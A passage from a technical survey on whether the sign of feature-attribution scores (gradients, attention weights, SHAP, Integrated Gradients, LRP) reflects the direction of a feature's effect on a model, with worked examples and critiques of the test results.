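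They also claim that if the probability rises strictly with a feature, the gradient meets their strong definition, under which a score of zero means no effect. This claim is slightly too strong, because the function φ(x³) rises strictly everywhere but its gradient at x = 0 is zero.

As with the overdrawn account, a correct gradient can have the opposite sign to the feature's contribution as measured by removal. At x = −0.5, the detector's gradient is about −0.25, but replacing x with 0 lowers the probability of an anomaly from 0.56 to 0.50, so the feature's present value supports classifying the input as an anomaly.

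In the same paper, Potyka and colleagues compared several methods on logistic regression, where the weights give the sign of every slope. For one person in a diabetes dataset, SHAP scored body mass index at −0.006 although its weight was +2.855. Potyka and colleagues conclude that SHAP does not seem to capture the model's behaviour, but SHAP measures effects relative to the average, so someone slightly below average should get a small negative score. A result for SILO is harder to defend, because SILO fits a linear model to similar training examples and so does estimate a slope. In a breast cancer dataset, it gave a score of −0.583 to a feature with a weight of +2.260.

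### Why attention weights are never negative

Attention weights are the best-known scores that have no negative values. In a transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, the weight of token t is

αₜ = exp(q · kₜ / √d) / Σᵤ exp(q · kᵤ / √d)

Here q is a vector for the position that is reading, kₜ is a vector for the token it reads from, and d is the number of entries in each vector. The exponential function is always positive, and the division makes the weights add up to 1. Every token therefore gets a positive weight, whatever its effect on the answer.

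Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, analyse a model with a single attention layer, which makes it possible to see where the direction of the effect comes from. With one attention head, the output is

f = Σ αₜ sₜ

where sₜ is the token's content (its value vector) multiplied by the weights of the final layer. Suppose three tokens have attention weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and values of s of 1, 4 and −2. The output is 0.5 + 1.2 − 0.4 = 1.3. The third token lowers the output by 0.4, but its attention weight is still +0.2. The token with the largest attention weight also contributes less than half as much as the second token.

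Attention × gradient multiplies each attention weight by the slope of the output with respect to that weight. In this model the slope is sₜ, so the scores are 0.5, 1.2 and −0.4, which equal the three contributions.

Lopardo and colleagues show a similar difference in a sentiment classifier. They compared seven ways of scoring the words in one sentence. All seven gave "questionable" a large score, but only gradient × input and LIME marked it as negative. LIME fits a simple linear model to the classifier's outputs on altered versions of the text. Only the two attention scores ranked "popular" highest.

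Attention weights had been controversial as explanations since at least 2019, when Jain and Wallace reported that the weights did not correlate well with other measures of importance. Wiegreffe and Pinter challenged part of that study's experimental design the same year. According to Liu and colleagues, this debate and the tests that came out of it addressed the size of the weights but not the direction of the effect.

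### The violation test

Liu and colleagues propose a three-step test of whether the sign of a feature's score matches the direction of its effect. Let w(xᵢ) be the score of feature i, and f(x) the model's confidence in the class it predicts.

1. Find x*, the feature with the largest absolute score.
2. Remove it and compute ΔC = f(x) − f(x without x*).
3. Record a violation if w(x*) · ΔC is below zero.

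Suppose the top feature has a score of +0.4, and removing it raises the confidence from 0.80 to 0.86. Then ΔC is −0.06 and the product of the score and ΔC is −0.024, so the score violates polarity consistency. A score of −0.4 would have passed. The size of the change doesn't matter, so with a score of +0.4, a rise from 0.8000 to 0.8001 would also be a violation. A method that gave every feature a score of zero would never fail, because the product would always be zero.

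The violation ratio is the share of inputs with a violation. Liu and colleagues measured it for nine attribution methods on nine datasets covering six tasks: sentiment analysis, topic classification, paraphrase detection, natural language inference, question answering and visual question answering. They used six models with a single attention mechanism (which they call general attention models) and two transformers. They removed features in three ways, by deleting the token, setting its attention weight to zero, or replacing it with a mask token (a zero vector for an image region), then averaged the results.

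Their most informative experiment tests two variants of attention × gradient, one that keeps only the sign of the gradient and one that keeps only its absolute value. The table gives the violation ratios on Yelp (restaurant and business reviews), AG News (news articles) and VQA 2.0 (questions about images).

| Score | Yelp | AG News | VQA 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.40 |
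| Attention × sign of gradient | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.27 |
| Attention × absolute value of gradient | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.25 |
| Attention × gradient | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.06 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that a method must be able to identify the direction of an effect. Giving raw attention scores the gradient's sign lowers the test result on Yelp from 0.31 to 0.16. This change leaves the absolute scores the same, so the test still removes the same feature, at least in models with one set of attention weights. The improvement therefore comes entirely from better signs.

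But multiplying attention by only the gradient's absolute value helps slightly more on Yelp and VQA 2.0 and much more on AG News. The resulting scores can never be negative, so the improvement must come from choosing a different top feature. Attention × gradient uses both the gradient's sign and its absolute value, which explains why it does so much better than either variant.

If a single-polarity method always gives a positive w(x*), the product is negative exactly when ΔC is negative. The violation ratio is then the share of inputs on which removing the top feature raises the model's confidence, which was 31% for raw attention on Yelp. A method without negative scores could even achieve a perfect result by measuring the effect of removing each feature, keeping the positive effects and setting the rest to zero. Its top feature would always support the prediction, so it would pass on every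 input without ever giving a negative score to a feature that counts against the answer.

Liu and colleagues discuss a Yelp review that contains both "good service" and "horrible garbage". The model classifies it as negative. A method with only positive scores has to present both phrases as reasons for this classification or leave one out.

### Results across models

The averages over all datasets and models show a large difference between the two types of model.

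| Method | General attention models | Transformers |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.425 | 0.468 |
| Raw attention | 0.309 | 0.454 |
| Input × gradient | 0.121 | 0.501 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.095 | 0.419 |
| Attention × gradient | 0.069 | 0.287 |
| Generic Attention Attribution | not applicable | 0.212 |

Generic Attention Attribution combines attention × gradient across all layers of a transformer. Of the methods tested on transformers, it gave its top feature the wrong sign least often, but still did so on about one input in five. Input × gradient did worse than random scores, although it can produce negative values. Liu and colleagues' summary that methods with only positive scores perform worst is therefore true of the general attention models but not of the transformers, where being able to give negative scores helped little because the sign was often wrong.

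Liu and colleagues suspect that depth is the cause. When they added nonlinear layers to the general attention models on two sentiment datasets, the violation ratio rose for almost every method. This supports their explanation, but the difference in the table could also come from the choice of tasks. They tested the transformers only on questions about images, while the averages for the other models also include the text tasks.

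### What other faithfulness metrics miss

Liu and colleagues also checked whether existing metrics would have detected the violations. Using LXMERT, one of the two transformers, and GQA, a set of questions about images, they grouped inputs by how many violations each had across the different ways of removing features. The groups' scores barely differed on four standard metrics, including sufficiency and comprehensiveness. For raw attention, even inputs that always failed the violation test had nearly the same sufficiency as inputs that never failed it.

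Sufficiency and comprehensiveness average over the top 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of features. Liu and colleagues observed that the second-ranked feature mostly had the right sign even when the top feature did not, so averaging hides the top feature's wrong sign. A third metric compares the ranking of features with the size of the effect of removing them. It uses absolute values for both, so it cannot detect a wrong sign.

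However, the metrics are better for comparing methods than for finding violations on single inputs. In the averages for the general attention models, comprehensiveness and violation ratio rank the methods in almost the same order, with only the top two, attention × gradient and Integrated Gradients, changing places. The agreement is weaker for transformers, where attention × gradient has the third-lowest violation ratio but comes sixth in comprehensiveness. Someone choosing a method for a transformer could therefore choose differently using the violation test than using comprehensiveness.

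### Objections to the test

The test checks only one feature per input, so an explanation with ten scores passes if the largest has the right sign, even if the other nine are wrong. Liu and colleagues present this as a minimum standard, since a method should at least be right about the feature it ranks highest. The test is a reasonable way to find bad methods, but a low violation ratio is little evidence about the other scores. Negative scores may also go largely unchecked if the top feature's score is usually positive.

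*Behind the [MASK]* (2026), a study of dementia detection, describes a check on several tokens at once. Masking tokens with high positive scores should lower the predicted probability of dementia, and restoring them should raise it again. This tests more of the explanation, but only its positive part. The study also averages each word's scores over all its occurrences, using both the signed scores and their absolute values. If a word scores +0.3 in one text and −0.3 in another, its signed average is zero, which makes it look irrelevant, but its absolute average is 0.3.

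Removing a feature also creates an unusual input, a problem the test shares with comprehensiveness and sufficiency. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this and reply that they used three ways of removing features that earlier research had found promising for this problem. They also accept that noise in the model can produce false violations, but consider such errors unavoidable in current evaluations.

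Averaging over three methods reduces the influence of any one of them, but it also hides cases where they disagree, which can happen even in a very simple model with ordinary inputs. In the example with three tokens, setting the first token's attention weight to zero lowers the output from 1.3 to 0.8. Deleting the token instead raises the output to 2.4 − 0.8 = 1.6, because attention weights must add up to 1 and the other two grow from 0.3 and 0.2 to 0.6 and 0.4. The first token therefore supports the output under one method and suppresses it under the other. In general, setting a token's weight to zero in this model lowers the output whenever the token's s is positive, while deleting the token lowers the output only if s is higher than the current output.

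The most serious objection is that the test is circular. An erasure score computed from the model's confidence equals ΔC by definition. The product w(x*) · ΔC is then a square, which is never negative, so erasure passes the test on every input. Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, make this point about removal tests in general. A test that deletes a single word is itself an attribution method, known as leave-one-out. Using it to judge other methods measures how similar they are to leave-one-out, so the most similar method scores highest.

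Ju and colleagues demonstrated this with a sentiment classifier and three attribution methods. Leave-one-out deletes the word being scored. Marg replaces it with likely alternatives and averages over them. HEDGE scores a span of text by replacing all the other words with padding. They then evaluated each method using each of these three ways of changing the words, with higher numbers being better.

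| Method | Evaluation deletes words | Evaluation replaces words | Evaluation pads unimportant words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.541 | 0.378 | 0.935 |
| Marg | 0.477 | 0.391 | 0.928 |
| HEDGE | 0.466 | 0.324 | 0.978 |

Each method ranked first when the evaluation worked the same way as the method. Ju and colleagues conclude that researchers should not use such evaluations to compare attribution methods.

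Liu and colleagues do not answer this objection in their discussion, and it affects their best result. In the one-layer example, attention × gradient equals αₜsₜ, which is exactly the drop in the output when the token's attention weight is set to zero. Setting that weight to zero is one of their three ways of removing a feature, so in such a model the method would pass a third of the test by construction. The match is only approximate in their models, which have further layers after the attention, and this may partly explain why violations became more common as they added layers. Separate results for each way of removing features would show how much of the advantage remains under deletion and masking.

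Circularity is less of a problem for the direction claim than for broader claims about faithfulness. Someone who reads a positive score as "removing this feature would lower the model's confidence" is making a prediction about removal, so removing the feature is the right way to check it. Gradient methods can fail that check, so a low violation ratio is informative about them. It is also useful, because computing a gradient takes much less computation than running the model again for every feature. But the ratio only measures how well a score predicts the effect of one kind of intervention, and does not establish that this intervention captures how the model reached its answer.

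### Later signed methods for transformers

Newer methods try to compute the direction of each token's effect from the transformer's whole calculation. *DecompX* (Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues, 2023) splits the representation at every layer into one part per input token and carries these parts forward separately. Most of a transformer's operations are sums, which are easy to split. For the curved activation functions, it uses a straight line from the origin to the function's actual value, so that the parts still add up. The parts then pass through the classifier, which gives each token a signed score for each class. The scores for a class add up to its logit.

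Scoring each class separately can prevent a misreading. In one example, the model predicted that one sentence followed from another, and earlier methods marked the words "or bolted" as important. DecompX showed that these words mattered mainly for a different class, contradiction.

The signs depend partly on how the method treats biases, the constants that a layer adds to its sums. No token is responsible for a bias, but the scores cannot add up to the logit unless the method divides each bias among the tokens. Modarressi and colleagues give a larger share to tokens whose parts are large and aligned with the bias. They report that in one example, adding the biases leaves the order of the tokens unchanged but "fixes the origin", the point that separates positive from negative scores.

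The rule for dividing a bias among tokens can change the sign of a token's score. Suppose three tokens contribute 0.6, 0.4 and 0.1, and a bias of −0.9 makes the logit 0.2. Dividing the bias equally gives scores of 0.3, 0.1 and −0.2. Dividing it in proportion to the contributions' sizes, which is what the DecompX rule amounts to with single numbers, gives about 0.11, 0.07 and 0.02. Both sets add up to 0.2 and rank the tokens in the same order, but the third token counts against the class under equal division and for it under proportional division.

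The paper's tests could not settle which is right. On a set of film reviews, masking the words that DecompX ranked highest lowered the predicted class's probability by 0.627 on average, compared with 0.416 for the next best method. Leaving out the biases changed this measure only slightly. The measure depends on how the tokens are ranked, so it gives strong evidence for the ranking but almost none for the signs.

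Later research has extended such methods to other architectures and longer outputs. LaTIM (2025) breaks down the interactions between tokens in Mamba models, which process text with a running memory instead of attention. *Contribution Weights* (2026) finds that a measure combining attention weights with value vectors predicts a token's importance better than raw attention weights alone. It tests this by removing the lowest-ranked tokens from maths problems, so the evidence again concerns ranking.

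In *DeltaTrace*, Liang, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain a language model's complete response, including its reasoning. They keep the response fixed and compute its log-probability twice, once with the original prompt and once with the chosen prompt tokens replaced by an end-of-sequence token. They then divide the difference among the tokens, using the slope between the two runs at each step of the calculation instead of the gradient. When two multiplied quantities both change, they split the joint effect equally. The resulting scores add up exactly to the measured difference, and a negative score means that a token made the response less likely.

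One test masks the highest-scored tokens step by step. In this test, with the model Qwen3-8B, DeltaTrace had the best result of seven methods on 10 of 13 retrieval and reasoning tasks. On maths problems, for example, it scored 0.232, while FlashTrace, another 2026 method, scored 0.349 (lower is better). The test masks tokens with the same end-of-sequence token that DeltaTrace uses to compute its scores, so Ju and colleagues' objection applies here too.

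The test also cannot confirm the negative scores. Masking a token that counts against the response should make the response more probable, but the evaluation keeps the lowest value reached so far at each step, which erases any rise. Two of the other measures set negative scores to zero or ignore them. One compares the size of the scores with the remaining probability, and the other checks whether the method finds the relevant evidence.

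Even a method with exact totals could fail the violation test. In the earlier example of x₁ + x₂ − 1.5x₁x₂, DeltaTrace splits the product equally and gives each feature a score of +0.25, as the Shapley value does. Removing either feature alone raises the output, so the test would record a violation.

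## The view that the sign says little about how the model computes

NeuroFaith and the violation test handle negative scores differently, but both rely on the assumption that a score's sign carries information about the model. Two papers challenge that assumption. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that a positive score from SHAP or Integrated Gradients is compatible with any behaviour of the model near the input. *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) shows that a popular way of keeping scores non-negative produces heatmaps that hardly depend on which class they are meant to explain.

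### Why a score does not determine a slope

In a model with a single feature, completeness fixes the only score at f(x) − f(x′). Suppose the baseline is 0, the input is 1 and the score is +1. Then the output is 1 higher at the input than at the baseline, but its slope at the input could be anything. For example, every function of the form

f(z) = z + c·z(z − 1)

has f(0) = 0 and f(1) = 1, so each gets a score of +1. Its slope at z = 1 is 1 + c. With c = 0 the output rises as the feature grows, with c = −1 it is flat at that point, and with c = −4 it falls steeply, with a slope of −3.

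A change to the model far from the input can alter the score without altering the model's behavior near the input. If f(z) = z for all z above 0.8 but f equals 3 at the baseline, the score at z = 1 is 1 − 3 = −2, even though raising the feature slightly from 1 still raises the output.

Bilodeau and colleagues extend this argument to many features with a second condition, linearity. Suppose a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature. A method is linear in their sense if it gives each feature the score it would get if its own function were the whole model. SHAP and Integrated Gradients are both complete and linear. One can therefore build a misleading model by choosing each feature's function separately and adding the functions together.

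The theorem also assumes that the feature can vary around its present value and that the baseline puts some weight outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about. The class of possible models must include functions that behave in any chosen way inside the neighbourhood and are piecewise linear outside it. Moderately sized neural networks with ReLU units meet this condition because they can reproduce piecewise linear functions exactly. Under these assumptions, for any score and any behaviour near the input, some model in the class has both.

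This limits what a user can infer. Suppose she wants to know whether raising a feature raises the output, and two models give the feature the same score, but the output rises in the first and falls in the second. If she answers "rises" with probability q when she sees that score, she is right with probability q about the first model and 1 − q about the second. These probabilities add up to 1, the same total she would get by tossing a coin. In the paper's terms, specificity is at most 1 − sensitivity, where each is the worst case over all models of the relevant kind.

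Bilodeau and colleagues apply the theorem to two practical tasks, algorithmic recourse and the search for spurious features. A rejected loan applicant seeking recourse wants to know whether to raise or lower some feature, but a positive score does not establish that raising it would help. A hospital looking for spurious features may want to know whether a model reacts to a watermark on an X-ray, and a score of zero does not establish that the model ignores it.

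### How often the sign misleads

The theorem concerns the worst model in the class, so a rule for reading signs could be right about almost every network that people train and still fail this standard. Even if there are infinitely many counterexamples, training may be very unlikely to produce one.

Bilodeau and colleagues calculate an error rate for a simple class of models, f(x) = axⁿ − x, where a is drawn from a standard normal distribution and the input is x = 1. They state that if the baseline average of Xⁿ is between ½ and 1, the score and the slope have opposite signs for 25% to 50% of these models. Their proof also assumes that the baseline average of X is zero, but they leave this condition out of the statement.

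The omission affects how often the signs disagree. With n = 2 and a baseline that is +0.8 or −0.8 with equal probability, the slope is positive when a is above 0.5, but the score is positive only when a is above about 2.78, so the signs disagree for about 31% of models. With a single baseline at +0.8, the average of X² is still 0.64, but the score is positive when a is above about 0.56, and the signs disagree for only about 2% of models. This baseline is close to the input, so the score measures a nearly local difference.

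The experiments used five tabular datasets (on wine, credit approval, chess, proteins and the age of abalone) and three image datasets (MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10). For each dataset, the researchers trained ten networks from different random starting points and took 20 test examples. They moved one feature at a time up and down by as much as 10% of its range and checked which direction gave the higher average output. They then tested whether the feature's score, compared with a threshold, predicted that direction. In a similar test, they checked whether the size of the score predicted how much the output varied.

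SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost all of these experiments. On the tabular data, the plain gradient, LIME, and SmoothGrad (which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input) sometimes did much better. These three methods use only the model's behaviour near the input. On images, all methods performed close to random guessing.

Part of this failure comes from the difference between a coefficient and a contribution, as with the overdrawn account. The researchers rescaled the tabular features to have an average of zero, and one of their baselines for Integrated Gradients set every feature to zero. With that baseline, a feature with a positive coefficient in a linear model gets a negative score whenever its value is below average. If the feature's values lie symmetrically around the average, the direction test would do no better than random guessing,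 even for this model. SHAP has the same problem. But a user could recover the slope exactly by dividing the Integrated Gradients score by the feature's value minus its baseline value.

This may also explain why Integrated Gradients generally did better when the baseline was each feature's minimum value, since the distance from the minimum is never negative. Even with that baseline, the results were often close to chance, so the mismatch cannot explain everything. The mismatch also does not weaken the theorem, which allows the user to process the score in any way.

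The image results are harder to interpret. Changing one pixel barely affects the output, and when the researchers tried smaller changes, rounding sometimes left the output exactly the same. The gradient should predict the effects of small changes well, so its failure on images suggests that the task was part of the problem. Bilodeau and colleagues offer another explanation, that the tabular models were simpler and so had more informative gradients.

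To answer questions about the model's behaviour near an input, they recommend running it many times on nearby inputs. They calculate that, for ten pixels of a possible watermark and a model whose output cannot change too abruptly, about 20,000 runs would detect a 1% effect more than 90% of the time without false alarms. This takes a lot of computation, but the reliability of the answer is guaranteed.

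### The reply that the score answers a different question

Sarpong and Commey attribute failures like these to a mismatch between the method and the question. In the one-feature example, the score of +1 is a correct and complete answer to how much higher the output is at the input than at the baseline. An applicant who asks why the model rated her above the average applicant is asking about that difference. If she asks what to change, she needs to know how the model behaves near her own values, which the difference does not determine.

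The reply works best for models without interactions, where each score is exactly the change in the output when that feature moves from its baseline to its current value. With interactions, a score is a share of the change in output when the features move together, and its sign may differ from that of the single change the user has in mind, as with the earlier function x₁ + x₂ − 1.5x₁x₂.

One of the paper's examples also fits the theorem poorly. In 2021, Ruishan Liu and colleagues used Shapley values to study eligibility criteria for cancer trials. They took a value near zero to mean that a criterion had no effect on the hazard ratio, a measure of patients' survival. Bilodeau and colleagues consider this inference unsafe. But their theorem needs features that can take more than a few values, and a trial can only apply a criterion or drop it. A simpler objection to the inference is that a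 criterion could raise the ratio when combined with some criteria and lower it with others, so its average contribution would be near zero.

Switching from SHAP to Integrated Gradients doesn't avoid the problem, because the theorem covers every complete and linear method. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) shows formally that methods tend to produce similar attributions if they satisfy completeness, linearity and sensitivity, which requires a score of zero for features that never affect the output. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) concerns rankings instead of signs. It proves that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete at once when the features carry overlapping information. The proof assumes only that some models fit about equally well but rank the features differently.

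The 2022 theorem bears more directly on the direction claim than on the other two claims about sign. If "effect" means the local effect, the theorem shows that a SHAP or Integrated Gradients score cannot be assumed to have the right sign. It does not show that the direction claim sets the wrong standard for faithfulness. Potyka and colleagues also proved that the gradient meets that standard for small enough changes. The theorem does not settle whether signs match effects measured from a baseline.

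A weaker form of the use claim still holds. Integrated Gradients gives zero to a feature that the model ignores, as does the version of SHAP that the theorem covers, which fills in missing features independently of the ones present. A positive score from either method therefore shows that the output depends on the feature somewhere, though perhaps not near the input. This reasoning fails for SHAP as Lundberg and Lee first defined it, because Janzing and colleagues have shown that this version can give large scores to irrelevant features. The theorem doesn't apply to NeuroFaith's scores, because they are neither complete nor linear. It also doesn't address the non-negativity claim, because the methods it covers return scores of both signs.

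### The case for positive relevance

A more principled defence of the non-negativity claim comes from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a family of methods that work backwards from the output. At each layer, they divide a neuron's relevance (its share of the output) among the neurons that feed into it. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) describes the governing principle as conservation, meaning that the relevances in every layer add up to the logit.

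Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2015), in *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition*, argue that relevance should also never be negative. They consider detectors that output zero if an object is absent from an image and a positive value if it is present. When the object is absent, they want the heatmap to be empty rather than contain large positive and negative scores that cancel out. A map that is both conservative and non-negative, which they call consistent, has this property.

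They recognize that requiring non-negative scores assumes that no pixel is evidence against the object. They also give two maps that are consistent but useless: one spreads the output evenly over all pixels, and the other assigns all of it to the first pixel. Because consistency cannot show that a map is right, they derive their rules from a further principle.

That principle uses a root point, a nearby input at which a neuron's output falls to zero. The relevance of each of the neuron's inputs is the distance it moves from the root point, multiplied by the slope. For neurons with non-negative inputs, the search for a root point lowers only the inputs with positive weights and leaves the others alone. This gives the z⁺ rule:

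Rᵢ = Σⱼ (xᵢwᵢⱼ⁺ / Σₖ xₖwₖⱼ⁺) · Rⱼ

Here xᵢ is the activation of neuron i, Rⱼ is the relevance of neuron j in the next layer, and wᵢⱼ⁺ is the weight between them if it is positive and zero otherwise.

A neuron that computes max(0, x₁ − x₂) outputs 1 when its inputs are 2 and 1. Lowering x₁ from 2 to 1 brings the output to zero, so the z⁺ rule gives x₁ a relevance of 1 and x₂ a relevance of 0. Gradient × input gives 2 and −1, which also add up to 1. Without x₂ the neuron would output 2, so x₂ halves the output, but the z⁺ rule gives it the same score as an input that has no effect.

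Montavon and colleagues tested the approach on images of a handwritten digit from 0 to 3 next to a distracting digit from 4 to 9. They trained a network to output 100 if the image contained one of the digits 0 to 3 and 0 otherwise. Most of the relevance fell on the digit the network had to detect, and the scores were non-negative, as the theory predicts. But this network had only one hidden layer, so the test could not reveal problems that build up over many layers.

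### Why later layers stop mattering

The z⁺ rule multiplies the relevances of one layer by a matrix Z, whose entries are the fractions in the formula. None of these fractions is negative, and those for any one neuron j add up to 1. For a network with n layers, the heatmap is

R = Z₁Z₂ … Zₙv

where v contains the logit of the chosen class and zeros for all other classes. The backward pass starts with Zₙ, the matrix of the last layer, and ends with Z₁. Every score has the same sign as the logit, so the map is entirely non-negative if the logit is positive and has no positive scores if the logit is negative. The sign therefore cannot distinguish one pixel from another.

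The pattern of the scores also loses information. Suppose each layer has two neurons and the same matrix:

Z = ⅓ · [[2, 1], [1, 2]]

Relevance could start at (1, 0) for one class and (0, 1) for another, which are as different as two non-negative starting points can be. The matrix leaves the vector (1, 1) unchanged (eigenvalue 1) and shrinks (1, −1) to a third of its length (eigenvalue ⅓). The difference between the two starting points is (1, −1), so after n layers only (⅓)ⁿ of it remains.

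| Layers passed | Map for class A | Map for class B | Difference remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 100% |
| 1 | (0.667, 0.333) | (0.333, 0.667) | 33.3% |
| 2 | (0.556, 0.444) | (0.444, 0.556) | 11.1% |
| 5 | (0.502, 0.498) | (0.498, 0.502) | 0.4% |

Sixt and colleagues prove a general version for matrices that differ from layer to layer. As more non-negative matrices are multiplied together, their product approaches a rank-one matrix, in which every column is a multiple of the same vector c. This holds if the matrices converge to a limit that has no column of zeros and no two columns at right angles. The columns of the product span a cone. Multiplying by another non-negative matrix replaces them with mixtures of the old columns, which lie inside that cone, so the cone narrows towards a single line.

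When the product of the early layers' matrices is close to rank one, it turns any relevance from the later layers into roughly a multiple of c. The later layers can then change only the map's overall strength and whether its sign is reversed. Software usually rescales a heatmap before displaying it, which removes differences in strength. The displayed map is then roughly c, possibly with its sign reversed, and c depends on the image and the early layers, even though the last layer determines which class the model predicts.

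The theorem covers infinite products of matrices, so Sixt and colleagues ran simulations to check whether the problem also arises in a network with 16 layers. They multiplied random matrices with the layer sizes of VGG-16, a standard image classifier. When the matrices were non-negative, the product converged exponentially fast, and after seven multiplications its columns pointed in the same direction up to rounding error. Convergence is slower in convolutional layers, which combine only neighbouring positions.

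Negative entries can prevent the collapse, but not always. If we replace Z in the example with [[2, −1], [−1, 2]], whose columns also sum to 1, the maps for the two classes after five layers are (122, −121) and (−121, 122). They are almost exact opposites, so this product is also close to rank one, but the sign of the map now depends on the class. The scores are also, in magnitude, more than a hundred times the output they are supposed to divide up.

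Trained networks show both effects. LRP-αβ, a variant of LRP, propagates positive and negative contributions separately, with weights α and β. In tests by Sixt and colleagues, it still converged with the most common setting, α = 2 and β = 1. Larger weights reduced the convergence in VGG-16 but made the heatmaps noisy.

### Tests on image classifiers

Sixt and colleagues tested VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a small six-layer network on 200 images. Their most direct test compared the heatmap for the correct class with the heatmap for a random class, using SSIM, a similarity index that equals 1 for identical images. The similarity was very close to 1 for the methods that converge and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the others. In one example, the z⁺ rule produced almost the same map for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel".

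In another test, the researchers replaced the network's weights with random numbers, starting from the last layer. The maps from the same methods stayed nearly the same even after some of the convolutional layers had random weights. For the z⁺ rule, randomizing the last layer sometimes reversed the sign of the whole map but left its pattern intact. The researchers therefore compared the original map with both the new map and its negative, and reported the higher similarity.

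The third test measured the angle between two random relevance vectors as they moved back through the network from a late layer. The vectors became almost parallel, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.99, for every method except DeepLIFT and basic LRP-z. LRP-αβ with α = 5 and β = 4 was the partial exception, in VGG-16. In the small network, the median cosine similarity for the z⁺ rule differed from 1 by less than one millionth.

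The two methods that passed use negative scores. LRP-z keeps positive and negative contributions together, and in ReLU networks it gives the same result as gradient × input. DeepLIFT divides up the difference between the model's output for the given input and its output for a reference input, and lets positive and negative relevance influence each other at every layer. When the researchers removed that mixing from DeepLIFT, it converged like the methods that failed. This is good evidence that separating the signs causes the collapse, because the rest of the method stayed the same.

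These results refute the non-negativity claim for the z⁺ rule in deep networks, because forcing the scores to be non-negative makes the maps insensitive to the class. They also undermine the use claim for such scores. If the same pixels score above zero for both the cat and the spaniel, a positive score cannot show that the model used those pixels to choose "cat". The results do not affect NeuroFaith's concept scores, which do not come from a chain of non-negative matrices. They strengthen the direction claim, because Sixt and colleagues conclude that negative relevance is crucial for avoiding convergence.

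Raw attention weights from a single layer involve no such chain either. But the argument should apply to attention rollout, which multiplies attention matrices across layers. Rollout also adds an identity matrix at each layer, which slows the convergence.

### Mixed rules and AttnLRP

Defenders of LRP had already noticed that some of its maps were insensitive to the class. As one remedy, Kohlbrenner and colleagues recommended using LRP-z for the final dense layers and LRP-αβ for the convolutional layers. With this combination, the maps for VGG-16 changed when Sixt and colleagues randomized the weights. But the later layers mostly made whole regions brighter or darker and could not bring out different details within them, because convergence began as soon as the signal reached the convolutional layers. In ResNet-50, the combination did not solve the problem at all.

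Contrastive LRP subtracts the map for the other classes from the map for the chosen class. This makes the result more sensitive to the class, but both maps have already passed through the converging layers.

The theory behind the z⁺ rule is deep Taylor decomposition. Sixt and Landgraf (2022), in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*, prove that if the root points stay fixed when a layer's input changes slightly, the method reduces to a form of gradient × input. If the root points may depend on the input, they can be chosen to justify any explanation. The z⁺ rule's root points do depend on the input, so the theory alone cannot show that the rule's non-negative scores are right.

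AttnLRP, which Achtibat and colleagues introduced in 2024, is a stronger reply because it doesn't require non-negative scores. Its main rules, as listed in *HiLRP* (2026), a paper on vision transformers, are to use a Taylor approximation for the softmax function that produces attention weights, split relevance equally when a layer multiplies two quantities, and pass relevance unchanged through LayerNorm, which rescales the activations. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) expresses a closely related method as the input multiplied by a modified gradient. Scores computed this way can be negative, so the theorem about non-negative matrices does not apply to them.

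This removes one reason to distrust the scores, but their signs still depend on the propagation rules. Suppose a simplified normalization layer divides a vector by its length, and the output is the first entry, x₁/√(x₁² + x₂²). At (3, 4) the output is 0.6, but gradient × input gives scores of +0.384 and −0.384, which add up to zero. The scores add up to zero in any layer whose output stays the same when its whole input is scaled up, because the slope in that direction is zero. A rule that passes the relevance through unchanged gives 0.6 and 0, which add up to the output. But x₂ does lower the output, which would be 1 without it, so the rule restores conservation by removing a negative score that had the right sign.

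*HiLRP* reports that AttnLRP conserves relevance only in transformers where every token can attend to every other. In other designs, AttnLRP either stops at a layer it has no rule for or loses conservation without warning when a normalization layer drives the relevance to zero. In tests of 14 methods on 10 architectures, no earlier method was reliable for every family of vision transformer. Faithfulness Correlation, a common metric, was indistinguishable from noise for every combination of model and method where it was defined.

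Conservation also doesn't guarantee agreement with erasure, and *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) examines this divergence. *Revisiting LRP* (2025) points out that existing rules for transformers don't attribute relevance to positional information. Some applications don't need the sign. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner*, for example, ranks the inputs of a forecasting model by averaging the absolute values of their relevances.

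### Disputes over parameter randomization

Adebayo and colleagues proposed the parameter-randomization test in 2018. They reasoned that if randomizing a model's weights changes its output, the explanation should change too. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) disputes the usual version of the test, which randomizes the weights starting from the last layer.

That version calls for caution. When only the last layer is random, the earlier layers still respond to the same edges and textures, so even a faithful map may keep much of its appearance. Passing is also weak evidence, because a method that returned fresh random numbers every time would pass. Sixt and colleagues also found a bug in the original implementation that had made the maps of one method, Guided Backpropagation, look identical when early layers were randomized.

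Even if the randomization test is unsound, the case against the z⁺ rule remains strong, because two other tests divided the methods in the same way. The comparison between the cat and the spaniel leaves all the trained weights in place, and the cosine test changes only the relevance signal. Arras and colleagues claimed in 2022 that deep Taylor explanations do not have the problem, but Sixt and Landgraf repeated their study and took it as a sign of how hard explanation quality is to evaluate.

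*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) accepts that these maps barely change when the model's weights are randomized. It proposes that a heatmap shows the information in the input that the model uses for its decision, and does not score the inputs. A bright region around an animal's ears would then mean that the model uses information from the ears, whether that information favours "cat" or counts against it.

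## How the choice of output and baseline changes the sign

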